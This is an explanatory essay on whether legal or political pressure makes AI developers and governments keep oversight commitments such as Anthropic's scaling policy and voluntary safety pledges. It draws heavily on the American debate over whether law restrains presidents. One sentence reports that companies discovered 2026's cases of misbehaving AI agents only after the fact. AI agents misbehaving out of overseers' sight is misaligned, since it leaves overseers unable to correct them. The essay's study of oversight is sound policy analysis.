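# Whether law or politics holds AI developers and their regulators to oversight commitments

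## What oversight commitments are and what could make them hold

An oversight commitment is a public promise by an AI developer or a government about how AI will be tested, disclosed, restricted or supervised. Companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to hold back any they cannot make safe. Governments have promised to check that work, and sometimes to stay out of it. Many of these promises carry no legal penalty if broken, and the rest still depend on someone choosing to enforce them. Legal scholars have long argued over a similar question about American presidents, namely whether law holds them to rules and promises or whether only elections, reputation and public opinion do.

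Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made one of the best-known commitments in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy tied safeguards to levels of model capability. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The promise demanded little of the company at the time, because language models were essentially chat interfaces, as Anthropic (2026) recalled, and the safeguards for the highest levels were left largely undefined.

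In February 2025, following the policy meant delaying a release. Safety staff warned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to be released, might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing out their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway, according to Bloomberg's reporting as retold in Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision painful. In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, when Anthropic's models were still at the second of its safety levels, he said the company's commitments had "held up pretty well".

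A week is a small sacrifice, though, and when Anthropic considered a larger one a year later, it changed the policy. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew bind him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens once he hears them.

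The commitment problem is that a promise is hard to believe when everyone can see that its maker will later gain by breaking it. Let *g* be what the promisor stands to gain from a breach, *L* what it would lose legally, and *P* what it would lose politically. The promisor keeps its word only if *g* is smaller than *L* + *P*. Anthropic's 2026 explanation amounts to saying that *g* had grown, because one company might be unable to put the stricter safeguards in place alone, and it would lose its position if it paused while others kept going. No statute required the pause, so *L* was close to zero. Anthropic did suffer some political loss. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that some people lost trust in the company's commitments.

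The old policy had also bound Anthropic less tightly than many onlookers thought. A footnote let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same thresholds without equivalent protection. The first version had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", but the second widened the exception. Williams and Freund, who write for the research group GovAI, had already thought it unlikely that the company would ever pause. They also describe how such a promise could fail less visibly: the company measured its own models, and it had an incentive not to declare that one had crossed a threshold because doing so would trigger expensive duties.

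### Four kinds of commitment

Anthropic's pause was a developer's voluntary pledge, the most common kind of oversight commitment. Seven companies also made voluntary pledges at the White House in 2023, which they intended to keep until regulation covered the same issues, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Sixteen organisations went further in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), pledging not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. They could still let their approaches "evolve", as long as they explained the changes publicly.

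The Seoul text supplies two terms used throughout the field. Frontier AI means highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, so a frontier model from 2024 no longer qualifies in 2026. California's statute instead uses the amount of computation in training. A safety framework is the document in which a developer states which severe risks it measures, what level of risk it would find intolerable, and what it will do if a risk reaches that level. Anthropic's policy was the first, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted something similar.

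The newest voluntary pledge is a one-page accord that Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed with President Trump in late September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", but it contains no enforcement mechanism, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* points out. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Deadlines help because outsiders can see whether a company has missed one.

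A developer's statutory duty may have much the same content as a pledge. California's SB 53, for instance, requires frontier developers to publish the kind of framework that several had already written voluntarily. The two differ in who can change the terms. Anthropic rewrote its own scaling policy in February 2026, but it cannot repeal the statutes that require the separate Frontier Compliance Framework it now maintains.

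Governments also make commitments, including the promise to supervise developers. President Biden followed the 2023 pledges with an executive order and a small testing body in the Commerce Department, the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. Trump repealed the order on the first day of his second term, and his administration cancelled requirements that developers share safety test results with the government, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. Developers and the public had little warning beyond the election itself. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) describes the institute, which now has a new name, as "a bit player" since the repeal.

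A government can also commit to limiting its own power, for example by promising not to require companies to get a licence before they release a model. Such a promise affects the other commitments, because a developer that expects officials to seize on a bad test result has a reason to test or report less. The September accord does not set out limits on the government. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* criticizes it for spelling out the companies' duties but not when, how or on what grounds the government may intervene.

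### How firmly American law binds a government promise

How hard it is for a US government to break a promise depends on the form the promise takes. A statute is the firmest form, because undoing it takes another act of Congress or a court ruling that it is invalid.

An executive order, a written directive from the president, is much weaker. It has legal force only if it rests on a power given to the president by the Constitution or Congress, and a later president can generally revoke it (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* follows one order through four administrations. George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton ended this requirement in February 1993, George W. Bush restored it in February 2001, and Barack Obama ended it again in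 January 2009.

Agency rules come in between. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute on how federal agencies act, normally requires agencies to make rules through notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, answers the significant ones, and publishes the final rule with its reasons, usually at least 30 days before it takes effect. The rule then has the force of law, and the agency must generally repeat these steps to repeal it. An agency can change a policy statement, however, immediately and without consulting anyone, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress.

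An agency may skip the procedure for "good cause", though courts read that exception narrowly. The procedure also does not apply to rules on a "military or foreign affairs function", whichever agency issues them, so a government that treats AI as a matter of national security may have more room to avoid it than one that treats AI as a consumer product.

Anyone with standing to sue can ask a court to set aside an agency's action as "arbitrary and capricious". This test is easier for a challenger to meet than the phrase suggests, but it still demands little of the agency. The judge asks only whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and gave a satisfactory explanation, not whether it chose well. The same test applies when an agency changes its position. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the agency must show that it knows it is changing its position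 and give good reasons, which need not be better than the old ones. It must explain itself more fully if its new findings contradict the earlier ones or if people have seriously relied on the old policy. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro*, an agency lost because it gave almost no reasons for abandoning a position that an industry had relied on for decades. The APA therefore allows an agency to abandon a commitment if it does so openly and explains why.

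How closely a judge reviews an executive decision depends partly on deference, the practice of accepting a judgment that the judge might not have reached alone. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts deferred to any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that on 28 June 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explains. Deference on factual expertise and policy judgment will probably survive, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Future is Loper Bright*. Judges would then probably still defer to agencies on whether a given AI model is dangerous, since that is largely a question of fact.

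Litigants usually want an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop. Richards notes that they cannot challenge the president's own actions directly under the APA. Instead, they ask the court to enjoin the officers who carry out the president's directive.

### Telling legal from political constraint

A legal constraint is a formal rule that changes conduct because it is law. It can work through courts and fines, but also through a lawyer's advice or an official's sense of obligation. A political constraint is a non-legal penalty imposed by voters, legislators, the press, staff, customers, investors or rivals.

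These definitions are easier to state than to apply to a real decision. On 25 September 2008, during the financial crisis, Treasury secretary Henry Paulson and Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke told congressional leaders that the Fed had reached the limits of its legal authority. When the meeting broke up in disorder, Paulson went down on one knee to the Speaker of the House and begged for legislation. The scene opens *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, a review of the book in which Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that law does not meaningfully constrain the federal executive. Paulson's plea is consistent with two explanations. The officials may have stopped because the statute did not let them go further, or they could have found a lawyer to stretch it but wanted Congress to share the blame for a bailout.

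Law and politics also work through each other. In *Presidential Power, Historical Practice, and Legal Constraint*, Bradley and Morrison (2013) insist that testing whether law constrains a president requires first specifying what constraint would consist of and how it differs from honest disagreement about what the law is. One mechanism they identify is that people attack and defend a president's acts in legal terms. If "illegal" is a more damaging charge than "unwise", then law has increased the political damage, and *L* and *P* are no longer separate quantities. Voluntary pledges may also have legal consequences. The Cato Institute notes an argument that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for failing to honour a public pledge.

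An actor that keeps a commitment may have wanted to comply all along. A year after the 2023 White House pledges, companies could point to more testing and watermarking, but Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, interviewed for MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), found it unclear whether they would have done these things anyway. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He cited a higher standard of safety, did not mention a legal duty, and described the delay as a significant concession. The company's shares, on the market for less than two weeks, closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's share price proves little about causes, so it remains unclear whether the delay was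 a sacrifice, a response to pressure from staff and the public, or something investors were glad to see.

A kept promise is therefore weak evidence on its own. We also need to know whether the actor did something other than what it would otherwise have preferred and, if so, which constraint made the difference. If *g* is zero or negative, neither law nor politics changed the actor's conduct. If *L* and *P* would each have been enough, the change can't be cleanly attributed to either one. The informative cases are those in which the actor visibly wanted to do something else and only one of the two pressures was present or changed.

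### From presidents to companies

Most of the scholarship on this question concerns presidents, so applying it to AI companies needs some justification. Like a president, the head of a frontier developer has wide discretion. Under its current policy, Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. Williams and Freund write that it will "effectively be grading its own homework". Outsiders who might object are slow to act. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Tolkien's slow-moving Treebeard, while AI went in four years from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Outsiders also know less than the developer, whose models they have not tested, just as Congress knows less than a president with intelligence it has not seen. Even the developer may learn of problems late. Sanger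 observes that companies discovered virtually all of 2026's cases of misbehaving AI agents after the fact.

The comparison between a chief executive and a president fails in several ways. No one votes for a chief executive, so public anger can only have an effect through customers, legislators or employees. Employees may be the quickest route, and unlike White House staff, they can take their skills to a direct competitor. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development, and Fortune (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

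Competition is the larger difference. A president may lose the next election by keeping a promise, but no rival presidency benefits in the meantime. A developer that pauses can lose customers within weeks. Each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer that everyone slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Rivalry can also encourage caution, and Fortune describes Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to look more attentive to safety, within the limits of what their customers will tolerate. Shareholders are a further audience. Anthropic had private investors from early on, and since its stock market debut on 19 November 2026 it has also had public ones, whose reactions affect the share price every trading day.

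Finally, the state can pass new laws against companies. Williams and Freund thought that releasing a model without adequate safeguards while the pause promise stood would have brought public scrutiny and "possibly regulatory intervention". A company may keep a voluntary promise to avoid having a legislature turn it into a statute. This is a political constraint by the definitions above, since no legal sanction exists yet, but it works only as long as the company believes the legislature would act.

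## The case that politics, not law, restrains the executive

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, doubt that legislatures act soon enough to make a difference. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they argue that politics, rather than law, now controls American presidents, and that the country is better off for it. If they are right, whether an oversight commitment lasts depends much less on its legal form than on who would notice a breach and impose serious consequences.

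The two professors reject "liberal legalism", the view that elected legislatures govern within constitutional limits while the executive and the courts carry out the law. They think this no longer describes the country. In *After The Rule Of Law*, Samples quotes their claim that the "legally constrained executive is now a historical curiosity". Healy points out that even Harvey Mansfield, a political philosopher who had written in the *Wall Street Journal* of "the need for one-man rule", found their confidence "somewhat alarming".

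The reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books finds two versions of the thesis in Posner and Vermeule's book. The bolder version is that James Madison's problem of making a government control itself is obsolete. The softer one is that politics still constrains the executive, more at home than abroad and hardly at all in emergencies. The softer version deserves closer attention. Posner and Vermeule themselves write that the executive is "in some ways more constrained than ever before".

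### Why Congress and the courts fall behind

Posner and Vermeule argue that Congress can't write detailed rules for everything a modern government does, so it passes broad statutes and leaves presidents and agencies to fill in the details. They take part of this account from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later embraced National Socialism. Schmitt saw that legislatures and courts work through general rules made in the past, while voters want someone to manage the economy now. Emergencies make this mismatch worse, because only the executive can respond within hours.

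Congress has to supervise the use of the power it delegates, but it knows too little to do so. Posner and Vermeule (2007), in *The Credible Executive*, an article that supplies much of the later book's framework, report that Congress had about 30,000 staff to watch an executive branch of 2.6 million civilians and almost 1.4 million active troops. On national security, expertise doesn't help much because legislators lack the raw information an expert would need. A president can withhold that information by invoking executive privilege or saying that Congress leaks.

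Legislators also have weak incentives to oversee the executive. Oversight benefits all of Congress, but the burden falls on the member who does the work, so each would rather leave it to someone else. Party loyalty makes this worse. When one party holds both the White House and Congress, its leaders can obstruct the minority's inquiries. Congress is also most likely to delegate broadly in those periods, so its oversight is weakest when it grants the most power.

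Madison expected ambition to solve this problem by leading each branch's members to defend their own institution. Posner and Vermeule reply that a legislator with a short time horizon gains little from making Congress as a whole stronger. They also argue that nothing guarantees a fight between branches would produce the right amount of checking, since politics has no equivalent of the price mechanism. The Claremont reviewer answers that ambition still works, citing House Democrats who objected when President Obama attacked Libya without notifying Congress, though the intervention went ahead.

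Courts act even later than Congress and know less. Most federal judges are generalists who learn about a dispute from the parties' briefs. When the government says that a lawsuit would expose state secrets, a judge cannot easily tell whether the claim is honest. The Supreme Court can review only a fraction of cases. Judges also depend on executive officials to carry out their orders and on the public to punish officials who refuse. In a crisis, the public may side with the president. When Abraham Lincoln disregarded Chief Justice Taney's habeas corpus order in 1861, the country largely accepted it.

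Law has restrained the executive in some famous cases. In *Youngstown* (1952), for instance, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills during the Korean War. Posner and Vermeule treat such cases as exceptions, at least while an emergency is at its height.

The president can act first by signing an order, which Congress can undo only with a majority in both houses, or two-thirds of each if the president vetoes the bill. Congress has tried to compensate with statutes governing how the executive uses its power, but Posner and Vermeule consider the best known of these, the War Powers Act of 1973, a dead letter. They think the Administrative Procedure Act has lasted because it is flexible. In their account, judges can apply phrases such as "good cause" and "arbitrary and capricious" more or less strictly, and Vermeule calls the resulting gaps legal black holes and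 grey holes.

But judges decide how strictly to review an agency's actions. The Claremont reviewer makes this objection and cites *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court told the Environmental Protection Agency that it had the power, and perhaps the duty, to regulate car emissions that it had declined to regulate. A vague standard gives discretion to courts as well as agencies, and an agency that can't predict how strict its judge will be may well behave more cautiously than the text requires. Posner and Vermeule show convincingly that legal checks are uneven and often late, but not that they are absent.

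### Whether the fear of dictatorship is excessive

If the legal checks are so weak, why has the United States never had a dictator? In *Tyrannophobia*, Posner and Vermeule (2009) consider whether the fear of dictatorship, which they call tyrannophobia and describe as a dominant theme in American political discourse, is what prevented it. They find this implausible. Dictatorship has never existed in the United States or even been likely, they argue, and the fear of it is irrational and gets in the way of needed reform. The reasoning, according to The Nation's *Eric Posner's Democracy for the Few*, is that people can fear concentrated power so much that they bring more harm on themselves than the concentration would.

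Their alternative explanation, Samples reports, is that the American public is too wealthy and educated for a president to hold truly unbounded power. Comparative research gives this some support. *Why Democracies Survive*, a *Journal of Democracy* essay on democratic breakdown and survival between 1920 and 2019, concludes that affluent democracies remain very likely to endure if their wealth comes from industry and not from oil or minerals. Turkey is one of a few exceptions.

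Ansell and Samuels (2015), in *Inequality and Democratic Survival*, accept the conventional wisdom that democracy lasts in rich countries, but argue that stability also depends on how the wealth is distributed. They associate unequal landholding with democratic collapse. AFT's *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy* goes further and finds that economic inequality is now the key structural predictor of democratic erosion, rather than wealth, growth or the age of a democracy, and that the United States looks much like other eroding democracies.

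Part of this disagreement is about what counts as failure. A democracy breaks down when it stops being a democracy, and it erodes when elections continue but the government takes control of the press, universities or electoral rules. Wealth may protect a country from breakdown but do much less against erosion. That would be a problem for Posner and Vermeule, whose argument depends not only on elections but also on a press that can expose a president and an opposition that can gain from the exposure. A country can lose much of both and still be counted as a democracy in a dataset.

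The claim that fear of tyranny did no good is harder to test. The United States has been both rich and afraid of tyrants for most of its history, so its record can't separate the effects of wealth from those of fear. Ginsburg, in *The Value of "Tyrannophobia"*, argues that this fear helps democracies survive, and that hand-wringing can be necessary to keep political competition alive. On this view, the fact that nothing has gone wrong is not a reason to stop worrying, because the worry may have helped prevent it. A fair test would examine whether rich democracies whose citizens do not fear dictatorship do equally well.

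### Why a well-meaning president needs to be believed

Elections come only every few years, but in *The Credible Executive* Posner and Vermeule add a political constraint that operates between elections, the president's need for trust. They define a well-motivated president, without requiring pure motives, as one who chooses the policies that voters would choose if they knew what the president knows. An ill-motivated president wants power or party advantage, and will say the same things in public as a well-motivated one.

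Voters can't tell a well-motivated president from an ill-motivated one, so they withhold powers they would give to the well-motivated one. In a 2006 poll, 26 percent of respondents believed that the National Security Agency listened to their calls, although President George W. Bush maintained that its surveillance program covered only calls with a party overseas. If he was telling the truth, he could not easily prove it.

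Bill Clinton faced a more severe version of this problem. In August 1998, after al Qaeda bombed two American embassies, he ordered missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan. Three days earlier he had admitted on television to an affair with Monica Lewinsky, and opponents accused him of using the strikes as a distraction. Clinton's counterterrorism chief, Richard Clarke, later wrote that the reaction made it harder to get follow-up attacks approved. No court had limited Clinton's authority, but he had lost some of the trust he needed to use it.

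A president can escape the dilemma by sending a costly signal, an act that a trustworthy president would take but an untrustworthy one wouldn't. Posner and Vermeule borrow the idea from the economics of hiring. An employer who can't observe how diligent applicants are may look for a qualification, because a lazy applicant would have found it more painful to obtain.

The clearest of their devices is an independent commission whose verdict the president promises in advance to follow. They ask what would have happened if Bush, before invading Iraq in 2003, had appointed a respected panel to examine the evidence for weapons of mass destruction and promised not to invade unless it found substantial evidence. He would have kept his legal authority to order the invasion, but using it against the panel's findings would have done him serious political damage. A president who secretly wanted the war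 for other reasons would not have made the offer. A commission appointed afterwards, like the one Bush set up on the intelligence failure, sends a weaker signal because it doesn't commit the president to anything next time.

Appointments across party lines work by giving a potential whistleblower access to inside information. During the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt made two Republicans, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, his secretaries of war and the navy. Both shared his internationalism, but they could have raised the alarm if strategy had drifted away from the public interest. Truman similarly gained from an alliance with Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator and former isolationist whose support for foreign commitments carried more weight because he had once opposed them.

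Presidents can also open their decisions to hostile or respected journalists, or seek the approval of foreign governments that don't share their private aims. George H. W. Bush sought such approval before the 1991 Gulf War. Sometimes a policy is credible simply because it goes against the president's known leanings, as when Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, went to China. That depends on luck, since a country won't always have a hawk in office when it needs to make peace.

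All of these devices take some control away from the president. Partners delay decisions, advisers who expect publicity may posture or keep quiet, and a whistleblower may have motives of his own. Posner and Vermeule don't recommend the devices in every case. But a gesture needs some drawback for the president to be credible, because an ill-motivated president could just as easily make one that had none.

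### The signal in numbers

Suppose new discretion is worth 10 to any president, and voters will support granting it only if the president accepts an independent commission. The commission reduces that value by 3 for a well-motivated president, through delay and lost control, and by 12 for an ill-motivated one, because it would expose or block what that president wants the discretion for.

| | Well-motivated president | Ill-motivated president |
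|---|---|---|
| Value of the discretion | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of a strong commission | 3 | 12 |
| Gain from accepting it | 7 | −2 |
| Cost of a weak commission | 3 | 6 |
| Gain from accepting it | 7 | 4 |

A well-motivated president accepts the strong commission for a net gain of 7, while an ill-motivated one refuses because accepting would mean a net loss of 2. Voters who see a president accept can therefore infer that the president is well-motivated. In general, the signal works when the discretion is worth more than what a well-motivated president gives up by accepting the commission, but less than what an ill-motivated one would give up.

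Now suppose the commission's burden on the ill-motivated president falls to 6. Both presidents gain by accepting, so voters learn nothing from acceptance and keep their earlier beliefs. Suppose they think the president is equally likely to be either type, and that they would gain 5 from trusting a well-motivated president and lose 10 from trusting an ill-motivated one. Granting the discretion is then worth half of 5 minus half of 10, or −2.5, so they refuse. Once presidents foresee the refusal, neither has any reason to accept a commission. The well-motivated president is as badly off as the ill-motivated one, and the public loses the 5 it could have gained.

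The cost could fall because the president might choose friendly members, give them no documents, or expect few people to notice if their report is ignored. The signal can also fail without any change in the commission, since an ill-motivated president who values the discretion at 15 instead of 10 would accept even a cost of 12. The people with the worst plans for a power may be the ones who want it most, and Posner and Vermeule concede a related point, that many terrifying dictators have been farsighted.

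They also treat the inference as weaker than the table might suggest. A president who accepts a real check is more likely to be well motivated, but one who refuses may think its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. The signal depends on voters understanding what the president has given up.

Posner and Vermeule criticize the law professor Neal Katyal's proposal for a separation of powers inside the executive branch, with competing agencies and better-protected civil servants, because a power-hungry president would never adopt it. They acknowledge that signalling does not constrain such a president either. Signalling devices help a good president to be believed, but a bad one can decline to use them, and the only penalty is that voters and legislators withhold further powers. By the first half of their own argument, however, the president already has enormous delegated powers and can act before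 anyone else. They answer that a president whom nobody trusts is a "helpless giant", unable to use even existing legal powers. That seems right for a program that needs new money or willing allies, but much less so for an order that subordinates can carry out the same afternoon.

### What voters cannot see

Samples objects that "a president exercising broad discretion for the national interest will often act in secret", and asks how public opinion could then control the executive. Posner and Vermeule's own model assumes that the public learns the effects of a security policy only after the next election, and perhaps decades later. A term without a terrorist attack might mean that the policy was good, that it was needlessly harsh, or that the president was lucky. Posner and Vermeule therefore give little weight to rewarding and punishing presidents by results, and rely instead on signals sent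 in advance.

Secrets do come out, and a president who expects them to may behave better now. Posner and Vermeule put some faith in presidents' concern for how historians will judge them. But this pressure is slow, and it works best on presidents who care about their reputation after death. It gives voters nothing to act on at the time, and surveys can't measure how voters would have reacted to a breach that never became known.

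Visibility doesn't always restrain presidents either. Samples points to the limited wars they have started since 1990. Polls showed that majorities wanted presidents to ask Congress first, and often that a plurality or majority opposed the war itself. Clinton and Obama went ahead anyway and, in his judgment, suffered no political harm. Presidents did seek approval from Congress for the three major wars of the period, which Samples reads as acting according to law. They may also have wanted Congress to share the blame if a large war went badly, but the limited wars are hard to explain if public opinion reliably restrains presidents.

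### A president who cannot run again

The Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, so second-term presidents don't face the most obvious political penalty, losing reelection. Posner and Vermeule reply that these presidents still need public support to push Congress to provide money and pass statutes. A president may also care about the party or a chosen successor.

Donald Trump's second term offers some evidence for this. Danner (2026), in *Trump's Constitutional Dictatorship*, reviews an inside account of the administration by the journalists Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan, which portrays a president with a vast appetite for power who repeatedly backs down when the consequences become too severe. So he still responds to some pressure even though he cannot seek re-election. This pattern would favour politics over law only if the consequences were political,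 but they could also include defeats in court.

Presidents may need Congress less than Posner and Vermeule assumed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Rethinking Conservative Approaches to Executive Power* (2026) quotes Gregg Nunziata, a conservative legal commentator, who writes that the administration "has no real legislative agenda" and governs by executive orders, emergency decrees and transactions. When a president asks Congress for little, it has few requests it can refuse. Nunziata is alarmed by the result, which he calls the "executive unbound", borrowing Posner and Vermeule's phrase. He agrees with much of their book's description of weak legal checks but rejects its reassurance that little is wrong.

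### Vermeule and Posner on Trump

In a *New York Times* essay of 31 July 2025, "Someone Is Defying the Supreme Court, but It Isn't Trump", Vermeule wrote that actual examples of the second Trump administration violating court orders were hard to find and open to dispute, according to the extract in Legal Insurrection's *NY Times Essay Notes That Trump Isn't the One Defying the Supreme*. He argued that the real defiance was a "lower-court mutiny", in which district judges and some appellate courts evaded the Supreme Court's orders or openly disobeyed them. Hot Air's *Harvard Law Professor* (2025) quotes his charge that they did so "in transparent bad faith".

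Vermeule proposed that the president ignore such rulings. He reasoned that the president's constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed implies an independent power to determine what the law means when exercising executive power. AlterNet's *Former Scalia clerk complains lower courts are bucking Trump 'like feudal lords'* quotes him as saying that a president who ignored such an order would be supporting the Supreme Court's authority. Vladeck, in *A Reply to Professor Adler*, called the essay "deeply tendentious".

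The essay is in tension with the book. If the administration obeyed nearly every order, then court orders were affecting a president whom the book would call legally unbound. Posner and Vermeule could answer that he feared the political consequences of open defiance. That would save the theory, but it would make courts an important source of political pressure. The remedy would also leave much of the judicial check to the Supreme Court, which can hear only a fraction of cases, as they pointed out in 2007.

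Soon after the Supreme Court announced *Trump v. United States*, Vermeule remarked that the ruling and the line of cases before it, taken to their logical extreme, amounted to a "maximalist theory of executive power". Executive Functions' *The President's Favorite Decision* endorses that description and reports that the second Trump administration relies on the ruling's broadest implications.

In *Thoughts on Trump and executive power*, a blog post from before Trump's first election, Posner (2016) linked to a piece on the subject and asked, "Does this make me a tyrannophobe?"

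### Whether the credibility devices need law

Posner and Vermeule accept that law plays some part in a president's self-binding. An executive order binds the president while it is in force, and courts may enforce it. But only the threat of political and reputational damage keeps the president from repealing it. They compare this to a dieter who tells friends he is giving up dessert so that a lapse will be embarrassing. The elder Bush's pledge not to raise taxes worked the same way. No court would have enforced it, but after he broke it, conservatives blamed him for Republican losses in the midterm elections.

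Watergate is a more mixed case, because both politics and law restrained the president. Archibald Cox served as special prosecutor under Justice Department regulations until Nixon had him dismissed in October 1973. Public anger preserved the office by forcing Nixon to accept a successor, Leon Jaworski. The Supreme Court then held in *United States v. Nixon* (1974) that the regulation bound the executive for as long as it remained in force, and ordered Nixon to hand over the White House tapes, which public anger alone had not obtained.

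Several of the other devices depend on law more than they first appear to. Posner and Vermeule acknowledge that a president who offered to pay damages for illegal surveillance would probably need a statute to create the right to sue and to supply the money. Even the judgment of history is aided by a statute that unseals classified presidential papers after twelve years, although in 2001 George W. Bush issued an order that let former presidents withhold records for longer if the sitting president agreed.

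Without law, independence is the hardest thing for a president to promise credibly. In 2007 Posner and Vermeule observed that presidents may accept limits on their power to fire agency officials because the limits make a promise of autonomy believable. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. *Influential Legal Scholar Jed Shugerman Talks to Andy Craig*, a discussion between two critics of the ruling, says it overturned 90 years of precedent. Craig's summary is that the president can now fire basically anyone in the federal government and Congress can't stop him. A president can still promise to leave a commission alone, but a president who can lawfully dismiss its members once they become inconvenient has less to fear from appointing them. In the worked example, that is one way for the cost to fall from 12 to 6. The ruling therefore also hurts a well-motivated president,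 who has lost one way to make the promise believable.

The next day the same court voted six to three to strike down Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. Posner and Vermeule would presumably treat that ruling as they treat *Youngstown*.

Kleinerman (2011), in a review of *The Executive Unbound* that shares the book's title, thinks the division between law and politics is mistaken. He agrees that laws do not enforce themselves, and points out that Madison also dismissed mere "parchment barriers" as inadequate. But he argues that legislators and judges can stand up to a president partly because they claim the authority of the law, and that if Americans came to accept that law is insignificant, the politics of restraint would lose its most potent weapon. Aziz Huq's *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* also defends law's practical force against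 the book, as do Richard Pildes and Julian Davis Mortenson.

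## The case that law restrains the executive, partly by way of politics

These critics accept that presidents mostly give way to pressure from other people, but they argue that Posner and Vermeule miss how much of that pressure starts with a legal rule. They describe several ways a legal rule can create this pressure, and each can fail for different reasons.

### Legal powers in the hands of political opponents

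Aziz Huq, a law professor at Chicago, objects in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* that Posner and Vermeule treat law and politics as substitutes, with politics taking over where law has failed. He calls them "interlocking complements". A president's opponents in Congress may have purely partisan motives, but they can act on them only because legal rules give them votes, committees and control over spending.

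His best example is control over spending. The Constitution forbids the government to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and two statutes make this rule hard to evade. An 1849 statute sends federal revenue to the Treasury, so the executive can't build up a private fund. The Anti-Deficiency Act, first passed in 1870, imposes civil and criminal penalties for spending more than Congress has provided. When President Obama wanted to empty the prison at Guantánamo Bay, his opponents added a clause to a defence bill that barred the Pentagon from spending money on transferring detainees. Their hostility was political, but without the spending rules they could have done no more than object.

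Obama also held back in the summer of 2011, when Republicans in Congress would not raise the statutory limit on federal borrowing. Posner and Vermeule urged him in the *New York Times* to raise it on his own, and argued that the public would support him. Obama said that acting alone would be easier, but "that's not how our democracy works". Huq thinks this is hard to explain if presidents hold back only to gain credibility. Bradley and Morrison are more cautious, since political considerations might have led Obama to the same decision. Lenders might also have avoided bonds whose legality was in dispute, and that financial penalty would have had a legal cause.

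Huq also objects to Posner and Vermeule's model because its officials care about policy outcomes but not about whether they reach them lawfully. Such a model will always lead to the conclusion that politics matters more than law, because it leaves out one of the main ways law could matter. Huq points out that federal officials swear an oath to the Constitution, and that even the George W. Bush administration went to some trouble to argue that its most controversial policies were legal.

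Huq acknowledges that the legal tools don't always work. Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974 to stop presidents from refusing to spend appropriated money, and President Ford then withheld more by reading the act creatively. Huq also admits that it's hard to tell who has won a fight between Congress and a president, because presidents tend to ask only for what they expect to get. He suspects that law and politics now combine in this way less often than they used to.

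### Why a calculating president might comply

In "Law and the President" (2012), Richard Pildes, a law professor at New York University, argues that even a president who felt no duty to obey the law would comply far more often than Posner and Vermeule imply, because breaking the law would have serious consequences for him. Oliver Wendell Holmes, the judge and legal theorist, described such a person in 1897 as the "bad man", who wants to know only what will happen to him if he breaks a rule.

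Illegality can raise the political loss *P* as well as the legal loss *L*. Bradley and Morrison write that when a president's rivals attack a policy as illegal, the consequences may range from oversight hearings to, at the extreme, threats of impeachment. They count such consequences as legal constraint, even if the president sees nothing wrong with breaking the law, provided that the penalty is heavier because the act is illegal.

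They also take up a suggestion by the legal theorist Frederick Schauer that illegality makes failure more damaging. Suppose a president gains 10 if a policy succeeds and loses 6 in support if it fails. The president will try it if the chance of success is above 37.5 percent. If the policy is also illegal, and failure would lose the president 15, the chance has to be above 60 percent. The law would therefore deter the president from trying doubtful policies, but not ones the president feels sure about.

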